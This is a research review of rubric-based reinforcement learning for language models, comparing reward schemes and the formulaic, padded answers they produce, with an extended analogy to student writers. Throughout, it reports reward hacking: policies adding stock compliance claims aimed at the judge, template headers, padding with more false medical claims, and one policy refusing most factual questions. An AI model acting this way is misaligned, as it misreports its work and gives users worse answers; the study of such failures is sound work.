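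A less drastic alternative comes from school testing, where item response theory estimates a pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, so a criterion counts for more when it separates good answers from bad ones. This method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO on hard medical and science criteria, which fixed weights give a policy the least incentive to meet.

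### Four kinds of prompt

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports additive training in science, dialogue and writing. Physicians' criteria don't apply there, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked 200 answers per domain against four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. Two judges also compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often they preferred the trained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

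| Domain | Reward for naming an item, as a share of the reward for adding substance | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers trained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 32% | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −8% | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 13% | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | 7% | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

In science, the judges disagreed mostly about completeness. The trained answers covered more, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked nearly all of the ones it preferred as containing unhelpful or repeated material. It evidently gave more weight to completeness than to the extra reading, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

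The researchers' explanation for the pattern accounts for medicine but for little else. It starts from the edit test, in which naming an item without analyzing it raised the reward substantially in medicine and had no detectable effect in writing. On that basis alone, science should have fallen least, because naming did not raise the reward there, but it fell further than dialogue. The researchers therefore add a second cause, which is that every rubric also rewards correct material that nobody requested. Both kinds of addition raise the reward most in medicine. But unrequested material raised the reward more in writing than in science or dialogue, and adding it made writing answers fail the test for unhelpful or repeated material more often than in any other domain. By this reasoning, writing should have become worse.

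Policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. In medicine and science, the additive reward was about the same wherever the new material went. In writing, differences in length made this comparison unreliable. The rubrics also differ between domains. Science has an average of 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other domains have 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

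A simpler guess is that writing requests often call for extra text. Another scene can improve a story, while another paragraph in an answer about chest pain delays the instruction to call an ambulance. The untrained model also had plenty of room to improve at writing, where its appropriateness score was the lowest of the four domains. Training it to imitate the example answers raised its WritingBench score from 49.2 to 63.9, close to the 64.6 reached with additive rubric training. Much of the gain was therefore available without a rubric reward.

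Additive scoring wasn't the best choice even for writing tasks. ProRubric raised appropriateness by 24.3 points, and the one holistic run scored 7.6 points higher than additive scoring, but grouping the original criteria made no clear difference. In science, grouping and holistic scoring each recovered at most 3.2 points when the wording stayed the same, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The case against additive scoring is therefore strongest in medicine and dialogue. In science, the wording of the criteria matters at least as much as how they are combined.

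Whether the writing result is a real counterexample depends on how reliable the judges are, since no person read the texts. A preference for length is unlikely to explain it. GPT-5.6-luna favored the shorter, untrained answers in medicine and science, but in writing it preferred the trained version in 266 of 300 pairs and the untrained version in four. Both judges could still be biased toward the kind of prose that models write, and their instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit and unnecessary length, but not style.

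The result is evidence against the claim that additive rubric rewards always make answers serve the request less well. It is much weaker evidence about formulaic writing, because each judge saw two texts for one prompt at a time, so a policy that began every story with the same sentence could have won all 300 comparisons.

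## Whether trained answers become alike

Most of the experiments so far measured whether answers became longer, less accurate or less suited to the person asking. Answers can have all of these faults without resembling each other, so similarity has to be measured separately.

A model may give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, or it may use the same layout and stock phrases for unrelated prompts. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of people who write and test prompts, calls variety among answers to one prompt "within-input diversity". Its participants wanted consistent answers for facts and varied ones for creative writing. But the argument about generic criteria implies that answers to different prompts will become alike, which researchers have measured much less often than within-input diversity.

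### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues most directly describe a template coming to dominate a model's answers. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to benchmark questions outside the training set. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it is too expensive to grade every training answer.

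In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the repeated headers and placeholder lists dominated the answers, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers had the same headers, or whether answers to different questions shared them.

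Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, borrows from a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. At each step, it leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, g_j}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and $w_j$ and $g_j$ are its weight and the judge's verdict, as before. At least three criteria always remain. All the answers to one prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

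Yang and colleagues suggest that, with dropout, a shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion no longer earns reward at every step, but they offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average. Suppose a narrow answer leads the rest of its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and a broad answer leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If every criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the narrow answer's lead is always 0 or 6, while the broad answer's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. Dropout therefore makes narrow leads a noisier training signal, which may slow the learning of shortcuts.

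Dropping criteria should work less well against a template shared by many prompts. The method chooses which criteria to drop separately for each prompt, so at a 50% rate a bulleted summary still earns reward on about half of the prompts that call for one. If a template satisfies several structural criteria at once, its reward advantage is also spread fairly broadly across them.

Block dropout deals with part of this problem by dropping criteria with similar wording together. In the rubric for the dice question, one criterion requires a logical, step-by-step order and another requires four numbered sections with headings. Dropping half the criteria independently removes both about a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a block removes both half the time. In general, independent dropout at rate $f$ removes all $r$ near-duplicates with probability $f^r$, while block dropout removes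 them all with probability $f$.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows the further change from using blocks. About half the criteria are dropped with or without blocks.

| Field | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Change from using blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
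| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Dropout nearly always helped late in training, but it hardly changed the best score a policy reached. The largest model peaked at 31.2 in medicine without dropout and at 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Anyone able to run periodic checks with the stronger judge would have done better to stop ordinary training near step 240 than to continue with dropout to step 600. But dropout's advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, so dropout doesn't seem merely to postpone the decline.

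The medical gains are also less certain than they look in the table. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. The exception was dropout on the 4B medical model. Dropping half the criteria scored 26.2 in the first run but 23.1 in the second, slightly below the run without dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table disappeared when they repeated it. The two block runs scored 25.1 and then 25.9. Comparing the later runs puts blocks 2.8 points ahead, as in the table's last column, but comparing the earlier runs puts them 1.1 points behind. The 7-point gain in science is probably too large to disappear in a repeat run.

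Ordinary training seems to have made the policies leave out the content most specific to each question, as answers written to a template would. At step 600, the 8B medical policy met 31.3% of the criteria on awareness of the user's context after ordinary training and 44.0% after training with half the criteria dropped. On communication criteria, the two were almost equal, at 35.4% and 35.9%. In science, dropping half the criteria raised the share met from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria that asked for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for those that asked for an example. At 4B, however, the difference in context awareness was only half a percentage point.

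Yang and colleagues also treat entropy as evidence of how alike answers are. In science, entropy was 0.295 with ordinary training, 0.347 with independent dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. The order was the same in medicine, with smaller gaps. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the model was in effect choosing among 1.34 tokens at each point with ordinary training and 1.41 with independent dropout.

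Low entropy can also come from repetition inside a single answer. Once a policy has written the same header five times, the sixth is easy to predict, so an answer that repeats itself up to the length limit will have low entropy even if no other answer uses that header. Entropy can also be high when answers share a structure, because a policy can put freshly worded sentences under the same four headings for every question. The entropy figures therefore show that ordinary rubric training made the text more predictable than training with dropout did, but not whether answers to different questions looked alike.

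### Counting stock openings and endings

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, come closer to measuring sameness across prompts. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four rubric-based rewards, then counted surface features in the answers to 541 prompts from IFEval and 1,200 from MulDimIF, another instruction-following test.

Two of the rewards, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, come from earlier work and use a judge that compares two answers using a rubric. The other two are versions of Liu and Wang's own reward, ReVeR. Its judge scores each answer separately, criterion by criterion, and can run a short program to count words or letters. The model that writes the rubrics was trained by imitation alone in one version and by imitation followed by reinforcement learning in the other.

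| Reward | Ends in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | Of those, claims compliance | Opens with a bold line or heading (of 541) | States compliance (of 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10 | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 58 | 47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 117 | 228 |
| ReVeR, imitation | 15 | 2 | 39 | 20 |
| ReVeR, imitation and reinforcement learning | 23 | 2 | 43 | 25 |

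After training with Rubric-ARM, a quarter of the policy's IFEval answers ended in a summary or self-assessment, up from 2% before. This is good evidence that a rubric-based reward can spread one formula across hundreds of unrelated prompts. The trained policy also failed 63% of MulDimIF's capitalization constraints, compared with 4% for the starting model. IFEval has a lenient mode that rechecks each answer without its first line, its last line or its markdown. The policy's accuracy was 12 points higher in that mode, so many of its IFEval failures came from text or formatting it had added around the answer.

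The Arena-Hard judge still scored this policy 9.1 points higher than the starting model, but adjusting for style cut the gain to 2.5 points.

The other three rewards barely changed how answers ended, so training on rubrics doesn't always produce this formula. Adding up criteria doesn't seem to be the cause. Rubric-ARM's judge gives a single preference between two answers, while ReVeR counts the strict requirements an answer meets and uses graded qualities to break ties. But ReVeR's rubrics average only about five criteria, more than half of them strict requirements, so a policy has few easy points to collect. The rewards differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Liu and Wang emphasize the judge's ability to run programs, because an answer's claim to have met a word limit doesn't affect a program's word count.

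Opening headings became at least twice as common under all four rewards, including both versions of ReVeR. Liu and Wang also used ReVeR to choose the best and worst of eight answers by the starting model, then trained on those pairs with DPO. That left opening headings almost unchanged, at 20 and 21 answers out of 541. This difference may arise because GRPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so a slight preference for headings can grow during training. Even so, only 7% of answers opened with a heading under the milder ReVeR reward, and Liu and Wang trained each policy once. They also didn't train a policy on a reward without a rubric, and such a reward might have encouraged headings just as much.

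The starting model can matter as much as the reward. In *OPD Before RL*, claims of compliance became common in the policy that had first imitated complete answers, but not in the one that had learned from a teacher's word-by-word probabilities. In a separate test on HealthBench, Wang and colleagues found that models prepared in these two ways had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the one that had imitated complete answers had much lower entropy and improved less afterwards. When a model already answers in only a few ways, reinforcement learning has fewer kinds of answer to reinforce.

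### Six stories for each prompt

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Li Auto and several Chinese universities, compares whole sets of creative-writing answers. Its method adds hints early in ordinary rubric training and later stops giving them. For each prompt, it finds up to five important criteria that the policy keeps missing and adds them to the prompt as hints. It then trains the policy to reproduce the resulting answers, but only those that score above the average answer written without hints.

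The test of variety used 32 writing prompts. Three models each wrote six stories per prompt: the starting model, one trained with plain rubric rewards, and one trained with RISE-RL. A judge saw two anonymous sets of six stories and rated which was more varied, from −3 to +3, in wording, organization, perspective, tone, imagery and overall. The judge was told to ignore similarities that the prompt required and superficial differences such as changed names. This is a sensible test of how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

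RISE-RL's overall score was 5.8% higher than the starting model's. The paper's text gives no corresponding number for plain rubric training, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary rubric reward makes stories more alike. It reports only that plain training worsened coherence and style.

RISE-RL's 5.8% lead over the starting model is also small in absolute terms. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. If the starting model scored about 0.5, RISE-RL was ahead by about 0.03, or 0.17 points on the judge's scale, where 1 point means "slightly more diverse". Each model's score also averages its comparisons with both of the others, so some of RISE-RL's lead may come from beating the plain rubric policy by a wider margin than the starting model did.

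Ratings of individual stories on the same benchmark show more clearly how plain rubric training changed the prose. The score for following instructions improved from 15.95 to 16.66, but the stories also became more overwrought (from 8.38 to 9.71), had more purple prose (from 7.82 to 8.84) and meandered more (from 6.99 to 8.26). The rating for being unsurprising or uncreative improved slightly, from 9.19 to 8.84, so the judge didn't find the stories more predictable. However, because the judge rated each story separately, these ratings don't measure whether the stories became more alike.

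Hou and colleagues print one story from each model for a prompt about a day in the life of a Roman gladiator. The story was supposed to be about 1,000 words long, with sensory details, some politics and no combat scene. The starting model adds nothing after its story. The plain rubric policy follows its story with "Word count: 1,000" and a note listing its political context, smells, sounds and internal conflict. RISE-RL's story has section headings, a word count, and long lists of the sensory details, emotions and political themes it contains. Both trained models' stories also include a combat scene, despite the instruction.

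The model with the best variety score wrote the most rubric-shaped answer in the example. The test may often have missed such endings because the judge received only the first 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) of each story. A note after a story of the requested length would usually fall at or beyond that limit.

The stories also share details that rubric training can't have introduced. The starting model and RISE-RL both titled their stories "The Weight of the Gladius". In the starting model's story and both rubric-trained ones, the air smells of roasted lamb, and in two of them the smell mingles with "the acrid smoke of burning olive oil". This is only one prompt, but it shows that the starting model already had its own stock of details.

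### The same narrowing without a rubric

Training can make answers alike even when the reward is one that a program can verify, with no rubric or judge's taste involved. For *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), researchers built a model that could answer database questions in five styles. They trained it with GRPO and a standard KL penalty, then sampled 32 answers to each question. Most had the same style. A different form of the penalty preserved much more of the variety.

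Training on ordinary reward models can also make answers formulaic, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found with small Qwen and Llama models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained the reward models on the same preference data and matched them for accuracy, then used two stronger reward models to estimate true quality. They removed one feature at a time from the answers and scored them again to find which features the training reward model rewarded too much. When a Qwen policy trained on a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward gain that the stronger models didn't support. Under the Llama reward model, it accounted for at most 4%.

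Training with Llama's reward model produced a different habit. The trained Llama policy left 98% of 300 plain factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before reinforcement learning, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. This response was more uniform across prompts than any in the rubric studies, and the reward had no written criteria.

The same study measured how often three publicly available series of models used formatting. Its use rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then stayed level during a final stage of training with verifiable rewards. This fits the evidence from fiction that much of a model's style is in place before the last stage of training.

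Claims of compliance look more typical of rubric training. They turned up in four separate projects with rubric rewards (one at Ant Group, two at Meta, and Liu and Wang's experiment). When Wang, Du and colleagues had a judge describe 228 pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much the training reward overrated them, self-praise was rare and no text addressed the grader. But the reward models in that study only output a number, while the four rubric projects used language models that read an answer and write a verdict. A claim like "all instructions are followed" may work on any judge that writes a verdict, with or without a rubric.

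A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning, so counting repeated phrases is not enough to measure sameness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the version that reasons at length had lost 62% of the base model's diversity on average, and the other version had lost 38%. On creative writing prompts, the reasoning version's score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for differences in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

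### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have counted templates across unrelated prompts before and after rubric training, with a model trained on a different reward as a control. Liu and Wang counted templates and included the starting model, but all their rewards were rubric-based. Wang, Du and colleagues tested other rewards without testing a rubric. Yang and colleagues trained for long runs and described the template clearly, but they compared one way of using a rubric with another.

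The experiment would start with several copies of one fine-tuned model. One group would train on an additive rubric reward, a second on a single overall score from the same judge when shown the rubric, a third on an overall score given without the rubric, and a fourth on an ordinary reward model. All groups would use the same prompts, and each would include several runs, since Yang and colleagues' repeated run shows how misleading a single run can be. Researchers should compare the policies at the same distance from the starting model as well as at the same training step, because a policy that has changed more overall will probably have picked up more habits.

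Each policy would then answer a few hundred new questions on unrelated subjects. Software could reduce every answer to an outline of its opening, headings, lists and ending, and calculate how often answers to different questions share one:

$$T = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in P} \text{sim}\big(o(y_x),\, o(y_{x'})\big)$$

Here $P$ is a set of pairs of unrelated prompts, $o(y_x)$ is the outline of the answer to prompt $x$, and the similarity is 1 for matching outlines and 0 for different ones. The effect of the rubric is $T$ after rubric training minus $T$ after control training, which uses the overall score without a rubric. If 20% of pairs matched at the start, 50% after rubric training and 45% after control training, the rubric would be responsible for 5 percentage points of the increase, but researchers without the control would attribute all 30 to it. Similar scores for meaning and for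 repeated answers to the same prompt would measure kinds of sameness that $T$ does not.

If rubrics make answers formulaic, policies trained on them should end up with a clearly higher $T$ than policies trained on an overall score. If explicit criteria make answers less formulaic, the rubric-trained policies should have a lower $T$. If the formula comes from earlier training, $T$ should be high from the start and differ little between the groups. Another group could train on the same rubrics without their generic criteria on layout and tone. A lower $T$ in that group than in the full-rubric group would show that the generic criteria cause the formula, and that developers could remove it by editing the rubrics.

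Much of this could be tested without training new models. Gunjal and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues each trained some copies of a model on rubrics or checklists and other copies on a judge's overall score. Any team that kept its models could give them the same few hundred questions and count the headings in their answers.

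## Where the comparison with student writers holds and where it fails

Until someone runs that experiment, the expectation that rubric training makes models formulaic rests partly on an analogy with students, whom teachers have watched write to the rubric. The analogy is only useful to the extent that the same causes act on both. Several do, but a model usually isn't shown its rubric and never runs out of time. Differences like these can either strengthen or weaken the prediction.

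### What students and policies have in common

A rubric covers only a sample of a wider skill, so scores can rise faster than the skill does, for students and models alike. Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents, with 5 to 10 criteria for each question. Its score on new questions of the same kind rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. On four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents, it gained about five points on average, mostly on two sets of GPQA questions. Part of that smaller gain could come from learning to give answers in the right form rather than from better reasoning, because the untrained model's GPQA scores of 25% and 24% are what blind guessing would earn on four-option questions. A class drilled for one exam would show a similar pattern, with a big gain on that exam and a small one elsewhere.

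Models, like students, are rewarded for their scores, but the comparison understates the pressure on a model. A student wants good marks but may also want to finish early or to say something true. During reinforcement learning, only the reward changes the model, apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which some teams leave out.

Both kinds of writer also pick up the easiest features first. In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, the rubric for an essay about a journey called for dialogue and a lesson learned. Students who had the rubric paid more attention to both than other students did, but often handled them clumsily. Their dialogue was usually minimal, and many added the lesson at the very end as an afterthought, as in "I learned a valuable lesson that day". When Andrade asked what earns an A, one student answered "a lot of good expressions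 and big words". Policies also learn to score easy points quickly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the damage to appropriateness came within the first 50 training steps, after the policy had written 25,600 answers.

Students may have more reason than models to improve a tacked-on sentence. Andrade's rubric had four levels for each criterion, so a student who tacked on a lesson could still earn a higher score by building the essay toward it. Most judges of model answers give only a yes or a no. Once a tacked-on sentence gets a yes, the policy gains nothing by improving it, so the sentence may stay clumsy for the rest of training.

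Finally, surface signs can satisfy the rater. Shell language in test essays and boilerplate in model answers are the closest match in the comparison, since both would fit almost any question. A student can write "The argument may seem reasonable at first glance" without saying anything specific about the argument, just as a model can add a stock disclaimer without saying anything specific about the patient. But the two don't seem to raise scores equally. When experts rescored GRE essays, they found no sign that shell language had inflated the marks, whereas the policy in *OPD Before RL* lost about half its score once the judge stopped crediting claims of compliance.

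One reason may be that human raters get suspicious of a template after seeing it in several essays. A training judge has no memory of earlier answers, so the ten-thousandth copy of a template earns as much as the first. Bhattarai and colleagues also gave their judge a list of expected keywords for each criterion. The list probably makes the marking more consistent, but it could also lead a judge to give credit for the word alone, and the team hadn't yet compared the judge's marks with anyone else's. On this point, the prediction is more likely to hold for models than for students.

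### Learning a rubric through scores alone

A student can read the rubric, and a whole class usually gets the same one. The rubric for the journey essay required at least five paragraphs for full marks on organization, so students could write to the formula by following instructions. A policy usually receives only the prompt, and each prompt tends to have its own rubric.

Unlike a student, a policy therefore ends up writing to an average of all its rubrics. Odd, specific requirements do fairly little harm, but anything that recurs across rubrics, such as headings and disclaimers, is more likely to make its answers formulaic.

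General criteria don't have to encourage formulaic writing, though. One of Andrade's rubrics gave the top mark for voice to writing that "sounds like a real person wrote it", and marked down writers who seemed to be trying too hard to impress with their word choice. A criterion like that on every prompt would work against a house style if the judge could apply it. Huang and colleagues' ornate sample story gives reason to doubt that it could.

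Students and policies also acquire templates differently. A test taker can download a template with 225 fixed words and use it the next day, without having written anything like it before. Reinforcement learning has to find a template by trial and error, so complete layouts should appear more slowly than stock phrases, as they did when Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge. But most policies have already been through supervised fine-tuning, which is their equivalent of a coaching school, and reinforcement learning can start from any templates they learned there.

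### A million attempts

Models in rubric training write far more than the students in Andrade's study, eighth graders who wrote three essays. In the longer runs of Hou and colleagues, a policy wrote 184,320 answers for scoring. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Scale AI, puts the count for ordinary rubric training on 12,519 medical prompts at about a million.

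This matters because practice on that scale can pick up advantages too small for any student to notice. Suppose that ending with a summary raises the score by one point out of 100 on average, while scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. A writer who compares $n$ essays that have the summary with $n$ that don't will measure the difference with a standard error of

$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

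With three essays of each kind, the error is about 20 points, too large to detect the one-point advantage. With 10,000 of each, the error is about 0.35 points, and the advantage is clear. GRPO doesn't run this test, but its updates accumulate in a similar way, so a slight bias in a judge or rubric can shape a policy even though it would never have influenced a pupil. This difference strengthens the prediction more than any of the others.

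The comparison is more mixed on effort. Students need time to write each extra paragraph, while a policy can keep adding sentences until it reaches the length limit, so padding should be worse in models. But nervous students also fall back on formulas because they lack time and knowledge. A model with some medical knowledge can use real facts instead, so its answers are more likely to contain too much than to lack substance.

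Students also usually have some reader in mind, even if it is only the teacher. Most of a policy's training answers go only to the judge. The policy starts with habits learned from human writing and human preferences, and these may partly make up for the lack of a human reader for a while, but a plain rubric reward does nothing to maintain them.

### One model, many readers

A student's formula mostly bothers one marker, while a released model's habits reach everyone who uses it. Thirty classes with different teachers might end up with thirty formulas, but they would all get the same one from a shared model. This wider reach doesn't make a model more likely to write to its rubrics, so it doesn't help predict whether the habit will appear. But a habit that is barely noticeable in one answer can become very noticeable when people see it across many.

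It also makes the habit easier to fix. A developer can change the rubric in the middle of training and correct the model for everyone, whereas a school system can't quickly retrain all its pupils. The closest equivalent in testing is Pearson's template detector, and test takers responded to each release by switching to new templates. A policy could also switch to new tricks, because a new criterion blocks only the ones someone has noticed. Changing the rubric during training therefore counts against the prediction, but only for teams that read what their policies write.

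### Training with the rubric in the prompt

If not seeing the rubric keeps a policy from writing to it, showing it the rubric should make its answers more formulaic. Several teams have tried this, and their experiments are the closest equivalent to handing out rubrics in class.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, took the idea for RuscaRL directly from educational psychology. Lev Vygotsky argued that learners can do more with structured help than they can alone. Later writers called this help scaffolding and added that a teacher should gradually withdraw it. Andrade used the same theory to explain her mixed results. She concluded that rubrics help students with writing just beyond what they can manage alone, but not with harder writing.

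In RuscaRL, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a different amount of help. The share of the rubric's criteria in the prompt for answer $i$ of $G$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. With a rubric of 14 criteria, the first answer begins with all 14 in view, the next with 12, and so on down to none for the last. In the main setting, $\alpha$ is 125 and $t_0$ is 0.2, so the help has halved a fifth of the way through training and has practically gone by 24%. After that, the policy learns from scores alone.

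The update also leaves out the rubric. The policy generates answers with the criteria in its context, but the update makes it more likely to write the good ones when given only the user's prompt.

On HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training, 52.0 after training on scores alone and 56.4 after RuscaRL. When the whole rubric stayed in the prompt throughout training, the model scored only 36.8. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model that always sees the rubric learns to rely on it instead of the user's request. Hou and colleagues report a smaller effect with their own method, which adds hints to the prompt. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 on HealthBench when trained with permanent hints, 57.9 with no hints and 59.4 when the hints were removed after 60 steps.

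Handing out a rubric wasn't enough in classrooms either, where the successful studies usually added feedback and revision. Hou and colleagues' hints resemble that feedback because they depend on what the policy's latest answers missed. On two science tests, a small model averaged 63.1 with these hints, 60.5 when the hints were the five criteria with the most weight, and 59.5 when they were random. Most of the difference comes from GPQA, where one model's score varies by two or three points between repeated tests, so the advantage is suggestive at best. The policy also writes a new answer instead of revising its old one.

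### How much carries over

Rezaei and colleagues use the rubric without having a judge score answers. They make two copies of a model. The student copy is given only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher copy, which stays fixed, is given both the prompt and the rubric, and it calculates the probabilities of possible next words at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

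They first added the rubric to the prompts of models that hadn't had any of this training, which raised scores by 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. Then they trained four models and tested them without the rubric. Scores rose by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, about 20% and 11% of the gain from adding the rubric to the prompt. Ordinary rubric training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised scores by 7.1 and 2.9 points, or 16% and 9% of that gain. These percentages are rough because the untrained models' scores differ somewhat between the two sets of measurements.

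That should make anyone cautious about the learning gains from classroom rubrics. Andrade's students had the rubric beside them while they wrote, so an experiment like hers measures the equivalent of the 45 points with the list available, not the 9 points that remain without it. Students may well retain more than models do. In Andrade's questionnaire, about three weeks after the last essay, students who had used the rubrics still named more of the criteria. But students who can name a criterion may not be able to meet it, and testing that would require another essay written without a rubric.

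### Whether seeing the rubric makes the formula worse

With the two Qwen2.5 models, Rezaei and colleagues' method kept answers shorter than training on scores did. The policies trained on scores wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long when each method was at its best, and up to 2.3 times as long by the end of training. The two Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering, showed no consistent difference in answer length.

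The longer answers also contained more mistakes. A language model checked the medical claims in answers to 300 HealthBench prompts:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| Trained on scores | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| Trained to match a copy that sees the rubric | 25.8 | 35.1% |

That is roughly 5, 17 and 9 false claims per answer. The model trained on scores had a weak judge. With a stronger judge, its rubric score caught up in medicine and pulled ahead in science, but its answers were still longer.

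A likely explanation is that the teacher copy, which is the original model given the list of criteria, isn't rewarded for each extra item and so has no incentive to pad. If so, the padding in ordinary training would come from optimizing the score rather than from knowing the criteria. The comparison with students would then suggest the wrong cause, since critics of school rubrics worry about students who know the list too well, and the policies that padded most were not shown the list.

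Rezaei and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher copy's rubric with a good answer that the model had written with the rubric in view. Scores fell from 27.4 to 25.3 for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and from 36.8 to 34.0 for the larger, whose answers also got longer. They suggest that a single example may leave out criteria or tie the student copy to one way of organizing an explanation. A writing teacher might have the same concerns about handing out a sample essay instead of a rubric.

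But there are also signs that this training can make answers more formulaic. When the teacher copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning sometimes mentioned the criteria, even though it was told not to. Rezaei and colleagues left the reasoning out of the training, which improved scores by two to four points. Hou and colleagues describe a question from a pregnant traveler for which one criterion required both a medical disclaimer and advice to see an obstetrician before the trip. The untrained model failed this criterion in all eight answers. By step 300, a policy trained on scores alone still failed it in five of eight, and one that had received hints failed it in none. The policy with hints learned to give both the useful advice about the obstetrician and the disclaimer, which is the sort of thing that makes answers sound alike.

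Zhou and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 answers to each prompt at intervals during training. With RuscaRL, the answers at first became more varied in both wording and meaning, then slowly became less so. With scores alone, variety fell faster, especially in meaning. This is mildly reassuring, but the test compared answers to the same prompt, not answers to unrelated prompts.

Creative writing is where the results conflict most. Three papers tested RuscaRL on the same benchmark:

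| Paper | Starting model | Before training | Scores only | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.4 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 30.3 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 40.3 | 43.3 | 38.7 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 64.9 | 64.9 | 42.8 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
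| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 40.3 in one paper and 27.9 in another, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The 22-point drop at 14B is the obvious outlier. Noise in the test can't explain it, because three repeated evaluations differed by only about a point. But all three were of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Hou and colleagues were also testing RuscaRL as a competitor to their own method. They say they used the best settings reported for RuscaRL, but its developers had chosen those settings for other models.

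Hou and colleagues blame the removal of the rubric from the prompt. In the two runs they plot, the reward collapsed at about step 100 and never returned to its earlier level. This is limited evidence for their explanation, because a policy without the rubric in its prompt has lost an answer key worth 30 points or more, and ordinary training never made up for not having one in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. One of the two runs trained the 14B model on chat, and that model still improved by 25 points on Arena-Hard. The collapse may have hurt the stories, but the plots don't include the run that produced them.

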